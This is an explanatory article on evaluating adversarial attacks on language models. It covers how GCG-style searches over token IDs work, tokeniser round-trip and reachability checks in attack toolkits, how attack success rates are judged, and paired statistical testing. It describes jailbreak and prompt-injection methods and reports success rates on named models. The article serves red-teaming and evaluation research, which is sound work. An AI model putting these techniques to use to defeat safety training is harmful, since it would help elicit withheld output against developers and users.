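# Token-ID input and text input in the evaluation of adversarial attacks on language models

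## How text becomes token IDs, and how attacks search over them

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input built to make the model produce output its developers trained it to withhold, or output that an intruder wants and the user didn't ask for. Many attacks come from an automated search, usually over token IDs, the integers that represent the entries in a model's vocabulary. Most potential attackers can only send the model text, which a program called the tokeniser converts to token IDs before the model runs.

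A small example shows the problem. Suppose a model's vocabulary contains the letters a, b, c and d and the pairs bc, ab and cd. A researcher's search returns a two-token attack, ab followed by cd. When the researcher feeds those two IDs to the model, it produces the forbidden output. A colleague then pastes the attack as text, "abcd", into the model's chat window. The tokeniser splits the string into a, bc and d, so the model receives three different IDs and refuses. The attack's reported success therefore depends on whether the results table uses the token-ID run or the text run.

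*Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI coding agents designed new attack algorithms, tested them on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist instructions planted in documents. The best algorithms made the model print "Hacked" in all 50 test cases. According to the study's appendix, both the search and the final scoring used token IDs. The printed attacks were decoded from those IDs afterwards, and some may not convert back to the same IDs. The 100% success rate therefore applies to attacks supplied as token IDs, and the rate for someone typing the printed versions might be the same or lower.

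### Vocabulary and byte-pair encoding

A tokeniser has a vocabulary, which is a numbered list of character strings (letters, word fragments and whole words), and a rule for splitting text into entries from that list. The most common rule is byte-pair encoding. Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a way to compress data, and machine translation researchers later adapted it to split words.

To build such a tokeniser, a developer splits a large body of text into single characters or bytes, counts the adjacent pairs, and adds the most frequent one to the vocabulary. The developer then counts again, treating that pair as a single unit, and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. This produces the vocabulary and an ordered list of merges. When the tokeniser later encodes a text, it applies merges earlier in the list first.

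Take the vocabulary from the example and number it: a = 0, b = 1, c = 2, d = 3, bc = 4, ab = 5, cd = 6. Let the merges, in order of priority, be b+c, then a+b, then c+d. Encoding "abcd" goes like this:

1. The tokeniser starts with single characters: a, b, c, d.
2. The top merge is b+c, and b and c stand next to each other, so they join: a, bc, d.
3. The next merge is a+b. There is no separate b left for a to join.
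4. The last merge is c+d, and the c has gone too. No merge applies any more, and the output is [a, bc, d], or in integers [0, 4, 3].

To decode a sequence, the tokeniser looks up the string for each ID and joins the strings, so [0, 4, 3] decodes to "abcd". So do [5, 6], [0, 1, 2, 3], [5, 2, 3] and [0, 1, 6]. Encoding "abcd" always returns the same one of these five sequences, which is called the string's canonical tokenisation.

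These are five different inputs to the model. Each ID selects a learned vector, and the model computes with those vectors and their positions. [5, 6] gives it two vectors and [0, 4, 3] gives it three, and nothing in the input indicates that both sequences decode to the same string. Any quantity that depends on the model's output, including the one an attack tries to minimize, can therefore differ across all five.

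### The chat template

The software around a chatbot's model normally puts a user's message into a template before passing it to the model. The template typically adds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and markers for where the user's turn opens, where it closes, and where the assistant's reply should begin. Many models use control tokens for these markers, which are vocabulary entries reserved for structure. If the toy vocabulary had two control tokens, 7 to open a user's turn and 8 to close it, the message "abcd" would reach the model as [7, 0, 4, 3, 8].

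The user controls only the middle of that sequence, and with hosted models even this control is indirect. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing attacks, explains that the customer sends messages labelled by role and the provider decides how to flatten them into one string for the tokeniser. When an attack adds a suffix to a request, the suffix therefore sits between the request and the template markers, and the tokeniser may form a token across either boundary.

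### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard example of a search over token IDs, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG is old for this field, but researchers still run it, and *Claudini* counts more than 30 methods derived from it.

GCG appends a suffix to the user's request without changing the request itself. It searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply with a fixed phrase, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, in the hope that the model will then go on to comply. Zou and colleagues preferred the whole phrase to "Sure" alone because a suffix such as "Nevermind, tell me a joke" could elicit "Sure" by changing the subject.

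The search needs a number to push down, and that number is the token-forcing loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p\left(t_j \mid T(x),\, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the suffix as a sequence of token IDs, $T(x)$ is the full input, including the template, request and suffix, $t_1, \dots, t_H$ are the token IDs of the target phrase, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each next token. At a loss of $\mathcal{L}$, the model would produce the whole phrase with probability $e^{-\mathcal{L}}$, which is about 14% for a loss of 2.0 and 100% for a loss of 0.

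The obvious way to lower the loss would be to try every possible replacement at every position and keep the best. A 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, the size of Llama 2's, allow about 640,000 single replacements, and each trial costs a run of the model. GCG gets by with far fewer trials:

1. It writes the token at each position as a one-hot vector, a list with one slot per vocabulary entry, holding a 1 in the current token's slot and 0 everywhere else. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every slot. This gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if another token took that position.
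2. For each position it shortlists the $k$ tokens with the most promising estimates. Zou and colleagues set $k$ to 256, which leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
3. It draws a random batch of candidates, 512 in their experiments, each of which differs from the current suffix in one token.
4. It runs the model on every candidate, measures the actual loss, and keeps the candidate with the lowest. Then it starts again, for 500 steps.

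The gradient is only useful for ranking candidate token swaps. It predicts the effect of a very small change, but swapping a token is a larger, discrete change, so GCG measures the loss on shortlisted candidates before choosing one. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) points out that selecting from the shortlist requires only queries to the model, not gradients. An attacker without access to the model's weights can therefore keep this step and make the shortlist another way.

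Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replaced the gradient shortlist with random swaps on Llama 3 8B and got worse results, so the gradient carries some information. But random swaps did much better than ordinary GCG when selection used a better objective that scores whole replies for harmfulness. Much of the attack's strength evidently comes from measuring candidates, each a particular token sequence, and keeping the best one.

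### Where text drops out of the loop

At the start of a GCG run, the software encodes the request, the template and a placeholder suffix, often a row of exclamation marks, into token IDs. The basic algorithm doesn't use text during the search loop. The gradient has one slot per vocabulary entry, each swap replaces one integer with another, and the model computes each candidate's loss from integers. After the search, someone decodes the finished suffix into text to print it or send it somewhere.

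One search step with the toy tokeniser shows what can go wrong (the losses are invented). Suppose the current suffix is [a, bc, d], with a loss of 2.0. One candidate, [a, b, d], replaces bc with b. Its measured loss is 1.4, the lowest in the batch, so the search adopts it. As text, this suffix is "abd". When the tokeniser encodes "abd", b has no c after it to merge with, so the tokeniser merges a and b instead and outputs [ab, d]. The search has never measured the loss on [ab, d], which might be 1.3 or 2.6.

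Searching over token IDs has practical advantages. A gradient over vocabulary slots can't be used to estimate the effect of inserting or deleting a character. Swapping one token for another also keeps the suffix the same length, which makes it easy to run hundreds of candidates in parallel, whereas a small edit to the text can change the sequence's length, as it did with "abd". Zou and colleagues also rely on token IDs when they optimise one suffix against several models at once. They can easily add up the models' gradients when the models share a tokeniser, because slot 4,000 then stands for the same string in each model.

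Zou and colleagues define the search over every sequence of vocabulary entries of a given length, including sequences that no text would produce. Implementations often narrow this search. Geisler and colleagues describe a filter that decodes each candidate, re-encodes the result, and discards the candidate if its IDs have changed, unless every candidate in the batch would fail. The changes such a filter detects depend on how much of the input it re-encodes.

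An attack found by searching over token IDs can still work when it is sent as text, even to a model with a different tokeniser. Zou and colleagues sent their suffixes to commercial models that had their own vocabularies and accepted only text. Counting a request as broken if any one of several suffixes worked, they succeeded on 86.6% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 46.9% with GPT-4. These percentages are for 2023 models and are no guide to current ones. Evaluators have to measure how often a suffix still works after it is converted to text and tokenised again.

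### Attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which an attack gets the output it aims for. A person or a program has to assess the replies to measure it, because the loss doesn't show whether the full reply is harmful. In one attack on Gemma 1.1 7B that Geisler and colleagues reproduce, the model produces the target opening with a probability above 60% but then completes the reply harmlessly. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) describes a similar result on Gemma-7B, using an attack that searches at random for a suffix that gets the model to say "Sure". When the suffix was too long, the reply often began with "Sure" but contained nothing that the judge counted as harmful.

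Under the strictest criterion, an attack succeeds only if the model outputs a given string exactly. Zou and colleagues used this criterion for one half of their benchmark, where GCG had a success rate of 88% on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, an earlier search that chooses a single position before trying replacements, reached 25% and 3% with the same number of candidates per step. The other half of the benchmark consists of requests for harmful help. There, they counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success, which can require human judgement.

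Human judgement is slow, and a faster substitute is to check replies for certain phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a set of stock expressions such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or "illegal". This crude test counts a fully compliant reply as a failure if it mentions that something is illegal, and it counts pure nonsense as a success. The second error is a particular concern when measuring how re-encoding affects an attack, since a damaged suffix might well confuse a model without getting it to comply.

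Most recent work uses another language model, the judge, to assess whether an attack succeeded. Geisler and colleagues use the judge that comes with HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and count a success when the judge's most likely answer is "yes". *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) uses the same judge and counts any score above 0.5 as a success. Other groups use other judges, and *AdversariaLLM* has a companion package that reimplements 13 of them.

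Even with the same judge and the same form of input, an attack's ASR can vary with the reply length and the number of attempts. On Llama 3 8B, Geisler and colleagues report an ASR of 29% for ordinary GCG when they generate and judge 128 tokens of each reply, and 35% when they extend this to 512. They score a single reply, generated by always taking the most likely next token. Zou and colleagues, testing Google's PaLM-2, sampled eight replies and counted a success if any of them showed the behaviour. A comparison between token IDs and text therefore has to keep the judge, the reply length and the number of attempts fixed.

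### Two meanings of "token-level"

The term "token-level" already has an established meaning in this literature. Najmuldeen and Mousavi give the usual classification, which sorts attacks by how the attacker constructs the input. A token-level attack, such as GCG, searches over individual tokens, while a prompt-level attack rewrites the request in natural language, by hand or with the help of another model. People often summarise the contrast as gibberish suffixes versus fluent prompts, which is roughly right, although some of the suffixes that *Claudini* found by searching over tokens contain quite readable instructions.

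From here on, "token-level" and "text-level" refer to how the input reaches the model, which is separate from how the attack is usually classified. A token-level evaluation feeds the attack's token IDs directly to the model, while a text-level evaluation inserts the decoded text in the prompt and encodes the whole prompt. Pasting a GCG suffix into a chat window is therefore a text-level evaluation, even though GCG is usually classified as a token-level attack. The attack in *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) needs a token-level evaluation, even though its text is as fluent as that of any prompt-level attack. It keeps the request's ordinary wording and only splits it into unusual tokens, so typing the text into a chat window would produce the canonical tokenisation and lose the attack.

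## Which token sequences text can produce, and how attack software checks

A search over token IDs can try sequences that nobody could send by typing. Software usually detects them by decoding each sequence to text, encoding that text again and checking whether the same IDs come back. In the toy example, [a, bc, d] passes this round-trip check, but [ab, cd] fails because it comes back as [a, bc, d].

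For a suffix $s$, the condition is

$$\mathrm{encode}(\mathrm{decode}(s)) = s$$

The seven ordinary entries in the toy vocabulary allow 49 two-token sequences, and 43 of them pass. With byte-pair encoding, a longer sequence passes exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens in it would pass alone, and longer sequences have more such pairs. At 20 tokens, a typical length for a GCG suffix, only about 8% of toy sequences pass. But GCG changes only one token at a time, so if the current suffix passes, a toy candidate can fail only at a pair that includes the new token.

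### From the suffix to the full input

The model reads the suffix together with the request and the template, so what matters in the end is whether the full input survives. Let $p$ be the request's tokens, and let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be the template's tokens before and after the user's message. The condition becomes

$$\mathrm{encode}(\mathrm{decode}(z)) = z, \qquad z = [t_1;\, p;\, s;\, t_2]$$

where the semicolons join sequences end to end.

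A suffix can meet the first condition but fail the second. Suppose the request is "ab" and the search has found the suffix [cd]. Each passes alone, since "ab" encodes to [ab] and "cd" encodes to [cd]. But when they are combined as "abcd", the tokeniser's top-priority merge joins b and c, so the model receives [a, bc, d] instead of [ab, cd]. The token bc is a boundary merge, a token that forms across the join between two pieces of text.

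A full input $z$ is reachable if the attacker can type some text that produces it once the template is applied. Normally only the text that the user's part of $z$ decodes to could work, because any other text would encode to IDs that decode to something else. Reachability is slightly stricter than the round trip, even apart from control tokens, which typed text often can't produce. For example, some templates trim spaces from the ends of a message, so a suffix that ends in a space may survive the round trip but lose that space in a real conversation. Other templates insert the current date, as *AdversariaLLM* points out, so a sequence that is reachable today may not be reachable tomorrow.

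### Encoding the pieces separately

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, includes an equation that boundary merges break. With $G$ for the request, $S$ for the suffix and Tok for encoding, it reads

$$\mathrm{Tok}([G;S]) = [\mathrm{Tok}(G);\mathrm{Tok}(S)]$$

The left side encodes the joined text, while the right side encodes each text separately and joins the IDs. If $G$ is "ab" and $S$ is "cd", the left side is [a, bc, d] and the right side is [ab, cd]. The two sides agree for many other texts, such as "ab" and "d", which give [ab, d] either way. The equation is therefore an assumption about the particular request and suffix, and Robey uses it as a step in a derivation without discussing when it fails.

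The derivation also appears in *SmoothLLM* (2023), a paper on a defence of the same name. The defence runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes the majority result. Robey wanted to know whether GCG could attack it. The natural approach is to average GCG's gradient over the copies, but this fails when the copies have different numbers of tokens, because the gradient has one row per token. The defence alters characters, which can change the number of tokens even when the number of characters stays the same. In the toy vocabulary, "ab" is one token and "ad" is two. Robey ran into mismatched gradient sizes within several steps of GCG.

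The proposed remedy is to alter tokens instead of characters, which keeps the length constant. Robey can then use the equation to keep the request's tokens fixed while altering the suffix's. The altered tokens only approximate what the defence does, so an occasional wrong token at the boundary does limited harm. The same shortcut is more serious in software that reports an ASR, because the attack's success is credited to an input made of separately encoded pieces.

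Robey also defines decoding as the inverse of encoding, but this holds only when text is encoded and then decoded. Decoding and then re-encoding changes four of the five toy sequences for "abcd".

### Other reasons a sequence can fail

Besides merges, an added space can change the token sequence. Many vocabularies have separate entries for a word with and without a leading space, and some tokenisers add a space to the start of every text so that the first word is encoded as it would be mid-sentence. SentencePiece, the library behind Llama 2's tokeniser, does this by default. When such a tokeniser encodes a suffix alone, it adds a space that was not in the original text.

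Many tokenisers also split the text into chunks before merging, and where they split depends on the surrounding characters. Llama 3's tokeniser splits a run of digits into groups of up to three, starting from the left. "12" and "345" are each a single token, but "12345" becomes "123" and "45". In many vocabularies, when several spaces come before a word, the last one is grouped with the word. A two-space token can therefore appear at the end of a text but not directly before a letter.

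Some tokenisers normalise text before splitting it into tokens. They may convert capitals to lowercase, or apply the Unicode rule NFKC, which replaces the single-character ligature "ﬁ" with the two letters "fi". If an attack search produces the ligature as a series of byte tokens, a tokeniser that applies NFKC to the resulting text will return the tokens for "fi" instead.

Many vocabularies contain single bytes so that the tokeniser can represent any character, but some sequences of these bytes don't correspond to any text. UTF-8, the standard way to store text, uses one byte for each unaccented English letter, digit, space or basic punctuation mark, and two to four for most other characters. The letter é takes two, so a sequence with only its first byte isn't valid text. Decoders usually replace such a byte with a symbol, often drawn as a question mark in a black diamond, and encoding that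 symbol gives the symbol's own tokens instead of the original byte. In *Special Characters TrOCR*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user who kept getting this symbol from a text-recognition model traced it to an ID that the model had output twice instead of once. If the vocabulary has no entry for a rare character, the character's canonical tokenisation is a series of byte fragments, which survive decoding and re-encoding only when they appear together.

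Last, a vocabulary can contain entries that no text produces. Suppose a developer added abc to the toy vocabulary, with ab+c as the final merge. Whenever "abc" appeared in a text, the tokeniser would merge b+c first, leaving no b to merge with a, so it would never output the new entry. Developers also often pad a model's table of learned vectors to a round size, which leaves some IDs with no corresponding string. A gradient search can score all of these entries because each has a vector.

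### When a suffix-only check is too strict

With plain merges, as in the toy tokeniser, checking only the suffix can pass a suffix that fails in the full input, but it can't reject one that would pass there. If the full text encodes with a token boundary between the request and the suffix, no merge crossed that point, so the suffix's characters merged just as they would alone.

If the tokeniser adds a leading space, the suffix-only check can reject a suffix that text can produce. Suppose the toy vocabulary also has a space as entry 9, and the tokeniser puts one in front of every text. The request "d" then encodes to [space, d]. With the candidate suffix [cd], the model's input, ignoring the template, is [space, d, cd], which text can produce because "dcd" encodes to the same sequence. But the suffix-only check decodes [cd] to "cd", encodes "cd" to [space, cd], and rejects the candidate because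 the two sequences differ.

Software can correct for this case by removing the added space before comparing. Without the correction, the search loses candidates that an attacker could have used, which makes the attack look weaker than it is. Accepting candidates that text cannot produce makes the attack look stronger than it is in a token-level evaluation, because the successes counted can then include inputs that nobody can type.

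### What attack software does with a candidate that changes

The simplest policy is not to check. The search then keeps whichever token sequence has the lowest loss, and the researcher must enter the finished attack as text to find out whether it still works.

The most common alternative is to drop candidates that fail the round trip. Geisler and colleagues describe this filter in their account of GCG, which they ran using HarmBench's implementation. Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, a compact version of the algorithm, applies the same filter by default. In the toy search step described earlier, the filter would have removed [a, b, d], and the search would have moved to the best remaining candidate.

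Sometimes every candidate in a batch fails the check. Under Geisler and colleagues' rule, the search then keeps them all and can move to an unreachable suffix. PandaGuard instead stops with an error that suggests changing the starting suffix or turning off the filter (*Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.gcg*). A comment in the code gives Llama 3's tokeniser with a bad starting suffix as an example of when this happens.

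A bad starting suffix could cause this. Suppose one pair of neighbouring tokens in a 20-token suffix fails the check. GCG, as described by Geisler and colleagues, spreads its 512 candidates evenly over the positions, so about 51 of them replace one of the two tokens at fault, and some of those will probably pass. If another pair fails elsewhere in the suffix, no single swap can repair both, and the whole batch fails. The fallback rule then chooses by loss alone until the search happens to fix one of the pairs. PandaGuard can start with several suffixes, all but one made of randomly drawn letters and punctuation marks, and it doesn't filter these before the search starts.

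The code also shows how a suffix-only filter can miss a problem at the boundary. PandaGuard puts a space and a placeholder suffix after the request, applies the template, cuts the text at the placeholder, and encodes the parts before and after it separately. The part before the suffix therefore ends in a space. The default placeholder is a series of x's separated by spaces. If the vocabulary has a single token for a space followed by x, as many do, encoding the full text would produce that token at the join, but PandaGuard gives the model separate tokens for the space and the x. The search therefore starts from an input that text cannot produce, and the filter accepts it because the suffix alone is unchanged by decoding and re-encoding. PandaGuard returns the finished attack as text, added to the user's message. An ASR measured by encoding that message is a text-level result, even though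 the losses that guided the search were computed on slightly different inputs.

The same applies to nanoGCG's output, which pairs the best string with the loss measured during the search. If the string encodes differently once it is in the prompt, that loss no longer applies. Gray Swan AI's tool also lets the user put the string anywhere in a conversation, including directly after the last letter of a word or in the middle of a message. Either placement can create joins with the surrounding text that a check on the string alone won't test.

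By default, all three programs also restrict the suffix to ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. PandaGuard decodes each vocabulary entry separately and excludes any that contain non-ASCII characters. This removes byte fragments as a side effect, since they decode to the replacement symbol. It also removes ordinary Russian and Chinese words, which an attacker could easily type, so the search doesn't cover all reachable suffixes.

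A search can also re-encode its candidates instead of dropping them. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* describes an attack that sends candidates to OpenAI's API, which accepts token IDs as well as text. In the paper's example, a search finds the tokens "abc" and "def", but the tokeniser always splits "abcdef" into "abcd" and "ef". The researchers re-encoded each candidate's text before sending it so that a text prompt could reproduce the results, and they noticed no effect on the success rate. They shortlisted candidates with a local model that had a different tokeniser, so they encoded the text separately for that model.

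Geisler and colleagues' other attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses re-encoding. PGD lets each position hold a weighted mixture of vocabulary entries and gradually adjusts the weights. To get an actual prompt, it takes the entry with the largest weight at each position, decodes the sequence and encodes it again. It then measures the loss on the re-encoded sequence and keeps the best one found so far. The GCG filter would discard [a, b, d], whereas PGD would convert it to [ab, d] and measure the loss on that.

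Re-encoding wastes fewer candidates than discarding those that change, but it has drawbacks. The sequence can change length, as it does here, and candidates of unequal length are less convenient to search. The gradient that suggested a swap was computed on the original sequence, so it may be a poor guide to the re-encoded one. The software also has to re-encode the neighbouring text along with the optimised tokens, because otherwise a merge at the boundary can still change them later. This matters more for the PGD runs that Geisler and colleagues report, which put optimised tokens both before and after the request and so have four joins, compared with two for an ordinary GCG suffix.

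*AdversariaLLM* encodes the system message, request, suffix and template together, and rejects a candidate if any part of the full sequence changes. This makes it harder to identify which tokens an attack may alter, because one token can span two parts of the conversation. In [a, bc, d], the middle token holds the last letter of the request and the first letter of the suffix. The toolbox includes functions that divide a conversation into its parts while allowing for such merges. It also saves the complete token sequence from every step, including the template, so that other researchers can see exactly what the model received.

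### How many more candidates the whole-conversation check rejects

*AdversariaLLM* compared the two kinds of check on data from 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts. nanoGCG's filter, which checks only the suffix, rejected 54.7% of the candidates. The whole-conversation filter, which also checks the boundaries, rejected 56.4%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points that the paper rounds to 2%.

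nanoGCG's suffix-only filter accepted 45.3% of the candidates, and the 1.7-point difference between it and the whole-conversation check is nearly 4% of those. The true share of unreachable candidates among them could be higher, because the whole-conversation check may also have accepted some candidates that the suffix-only check wrongly rejected, which would partly offset its additional rejections in the totals.

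In 94% of the runs, the stricter filter rejected at least one candidate that the older filter would have accepted. A small error rate in the older filter is enough to produce this figure. The data contain 250 candidates per run, of which the older filter would accept about 113. If each of those had a 4% chance of being unreachable, independently of the others, about 99% of runs would include at least one unreachable candidate. The 94% doesn't measure how many finished attacks were unreachable. A GCG run with the usual batch size of 512 generates more than 250 candidates in its first step, so the counts probably come from a sample of each search.

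The paper describes the worst cases in two ways. The main text says that up to 15% of the candidates that passed existing filters were unreachable. The appendix says that the new filter removed up to 15% more candidates than existing implementations. These are different quantities. For example, if the older filter accepts 45% of candidates, 15% of the accepted ones is only about 7% of the total. On either reading, some cases were much worse than the average, plausibly because some requests and templates end in characters that merge easily with whatever comes next.

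### The ASR gain on Llama 2

*AdversariaLLM* also reports that its corrections raise ASR by up to 28% over baseline implementations, with the same model weights, dataset and attack algorithm. This figure comes from running GCG against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on HarmBench's non-copyright requests. The researchers queried the model with the current prompt at each step of the search, and counted a request as broken once any prompt so far had succeeded. A run therefore gets many attempts, and its score cannot fall as the search continues.

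The paper attributes the gain to several tokenisation fixes together, not to the filter alone. These include fixes for misaligned spaces and wrong end-of-turn tokens, and the introduction also lists chat templates and batched generation. The paper doesn't break the 28% down by fix. Batched generation means producing replies to several prompts at once, and common software makes errors in it often enough to matter. On the same Llama 2 model, replies generated in a batch matched the reply to the prompt run alone for an average of 23 tokens before the correction and 52 after it. A different reply can get a different verdict from the judge, even if the attack hasn't changed.

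The experiment on Llama 2 compared two versions of the search, which would generally find different suffixes. The gain is therefore not a re-encoding gap, which is token-level ASR minus text-level ASR for the same finished attacks. The corrected version can do better because it optimises the input that the model will receive, and loses no steps to candidates that would change when re-encoded. If the whole-conversation filter works as intended, the attacks it lets through have a re-encoding gap of zero, because encoding their text gives the same token IDs.

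## How to measure the difference in success

If an attack search isn't limited to token sequences that text can produce, there are two gaps to measure. The re-encoding gap is the drop in attack success rate (ASR) when the finished attacks are sent as text instead of token IDs (token-level ASR minus text-level ASR). The constrained-search gap is how much worse the search would have done if it had tried only sequences that text can produce.

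The constrained-search gap is the ASR of a search over all token sequences minus the ASR of a second run of the same search restricted to reachable sequences.

### Why one gap does not predict the other

Suppose a free search succeeds on 80 of 100 requests when its token IDs are given directly to the model, but on only 40 when the same attacks are entered as text. The re-encoding gap is 40 percentage points. A restricted search might still succeed on 79 requests, because it can look for different suffixes that work and keep the same token IDs after re-encoding. The constrained-search gap would then be 1 percentage point.

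A free search might pass through several unreachable sequences before finding a reachable one that works. If all its finished attacks are like this, the re-encoding gap is zero. But a search that discards unreachable candidates can't take the same route and might get stuck on a suffix that fails.

Re-encoding the free search's attacks produces reachable sequences. A restricted search that tried every reachable sequence would therefore achieve at least the text-level ASR of those attacks, provided it allowed for changes in length, and the constrained-search gap could be no larger than the re-encoding gap. GCG tries only a small sample of swaps, so this limit doesn't apply to it, and a restricted search can even beat a free one by luck.

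*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) comes closest to measuring the constrained-search gap. It reports GCG attacks on Llama 3.1 8B for 100 HarmBench requests, counting a request as broken if the prompt from any step of the search worked. The ASR was 78% with nanoGCG's suffix-only filter and 77% with a stricter filter, which also rejects boundary merges and some control tokens that nanoGCG lets through. A difference of one request in 100 is too small to interpret, and because both searches were filtered, the result doesn't show what an unfiltered search would gain. The ASR fell to 73% when the search could also use non-ASCII tokens, which gave it more sequences to choose from, but chance could explain that difference too.

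To measure the constrained-search gap, a researcher should change only the constraint. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) shows why, using older attacks that replace words in a text. TextFooler had a higher success rate than an attack based on a genetic algorithm, but it also applied looser limits on acceptable replacements. When both attacks used the same limits, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often.

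### Where the re-encoding gap comes from

For each test case $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the attack succeeds as token IDs and 0 if it fails, and let $b_i$ be the same for text. Over $n$ cases, the re-encoding gap is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - b_i)$$

Now suppose that decoding is deterministic, so the model always gives the same reply to the same input, and that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same reply. If a full input survives the round trip, the model receives identical IDs in both runs. Then $a_i = b_i$, and the case adds nothing to the sum. Only the set $F$ of cases that fail the round trip can contribute:

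$$G = \frac{|F|}{n}\left(\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F} a_i - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F} b_i\right)$$

The re-encoding gap is the share of cases that fail the full round trip, multiplied by the difference between token-level and text-level ASR among those cases.

The gap therefore can't be larger than the share of finished attacks that fail the round trip. If 5% fail, the gap is at most 5 percentage points, and a researcher can calculate this limit with the tokeniser alone. A high failure rate is much less informative, because many of the altered attacks might still work. The round trip has to cover the whole input, or boundary merges will put some altered inputs in the wrong group.

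### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher has 100 finished attacks, one for each of 100 requests, and 80 succeed when entered as token IDs. In the round-trip check, 70 of the 100 sequences stay the same and 30 change.

Of the 30 that change, 24 succeed as token IDs. Only 8 succeed as text, including 2 that had failed as token IDs. Re-encoding can turn a failure into a success because it gives the model a different input, which sometimes happens to work better.

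The 70 unchanged sequences include the other 56 token-level successes, and these also succeed as text. The text-level ASR is therefore 56 + 8 = 64 out of 100, and the re-encoding gap is 16 points. The identity gives the same answer:

$$0.30 \times \left(\frac{24}{30} - \frac{8}{30}\right) = 0.16$$

Sorting the cases by both outcomes gives this table:

| | Succeeds as text | Fails as text | Total |
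|---|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds as token IDs** | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| **Fails as token IDs** | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| **Total** | 64 | 36 | 100 |

After re-encoding, 18 of the 80 attacks that succeeded at the token level fail, and 2 that had failed succeed. A researcher who retested only the 80 successes would miss those 2 and report a text-level ASR of 62% instead of 64%.

### Testing the paired results

With deterministic decoding, the 16-point gap on these 100 requests is exact. A statistical test is useful for generalising to other requests of the same kind. Kotawala (2026) makes this point about comparisons between models in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*.

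The usual test is McNemar's, which uses only the cases where the two outcomes differ. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, describes the exact version. If re-encoding were as likely to turn a failure into a success as the reverse, each of the 20 changed outcomes would be like a fair coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 would then occur about 4 times in 10,000, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

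Someone who saw only the two totals, 80% and 64%, would have to treat them as results from separate sets of requests. The standard unpaired test then gives a probability of about 1.2%, which is still fairly convincing. With half as many cases in the same proportions, the choice of test would matter more, because the paired test would give about 2%, below the conventional 5% threshold, and the unpaired test about 7%, above it.

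Pairing helps because some requests are easy to break in either form and others are hard in either form. The variance of the difference for one case is

$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

An unpaired analysis leaves out the covariance, which measures how much the two outcomes rise and fall together. In the example, the variance is 0.39 without the covariance and 0.17 with it. Including it narrows the 95% confidence interval for the gap from roughly 4–28 points to 8–24. An unpaired experiment would need more than twice as many cases to match this precision. Kotawala found a similar ratio in real data from 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, where the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the improvement "free" because it requires no extra runs.

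Pairing helps less when almost every item fails under one condition. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compared models' answers on the same images before and after degrading them. Pairing cut the variance to about a third for digital corruptions but barely reduced it for the most severe distortions, which left little variation in the results. If re-encoding broke nearly every attack, pairing would also add little, but the gap would be large enough to be obvious without it.

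Small gaps are harder to detect. Even if every change is a loss, the exact test gives a p-value below 5% only when there are at least six losses. With 100 requests, a re-encoding gap of 5 points or less therefore cannot be statistically significant at that level.

These calculations also treat the cases as independent. If a researcher tests one universal suffix on 100 requests, a bad pair of tokens inside the suffix will change all 100 inputs. The experiment provides a lot of evidence about that suffix but very little about how often suffixes fail in general. To estimate that general rate, the researcher needs many separately optimised suffixes, and should group cases that share a suffix when calculating the error.

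### Identical inputs, different replies

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions drawn from ASRs rely on comparing measurements that aren't comparable. A token-level run and a text-level run can differ in several ways besides tokenisation. The identity provides a way to check for these other differences. If any of the 70 unchanged sequences in the example has a different outcome in the two runs, the runs differ in something besides tokenisation.

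Batching is a likely cause of false differences between token-ID input and text input. *AdversariaLLM* found that on Llama 3.1 8B, batched replies matched the replies to the same prompts run alone only 19% of the time with common software and 71% of the time with the toolbox's own code. All the replies used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and should in principle be deterministic. Re-encoding often changes an attack's length, so its two versions may sit in differently padded batches and get different replies for that reason alone. Even a 71% match rate could produce false differences in ASR.

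Rounding can also change a reply. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how a tiny numerical difference can reverse the order of two almost equally likely tokens, after which the rest of the reply may differ. Batch size affects how a GPU groups its additions, and therefore how it rounds them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that greedy decoding didn't give the same output across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The paper recommends 32-bit arithmetic, which reduces the problem. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that outputs also differ between numerical precisions. The simplest precaution is to run every input alone, on the same machine and at the same precision.

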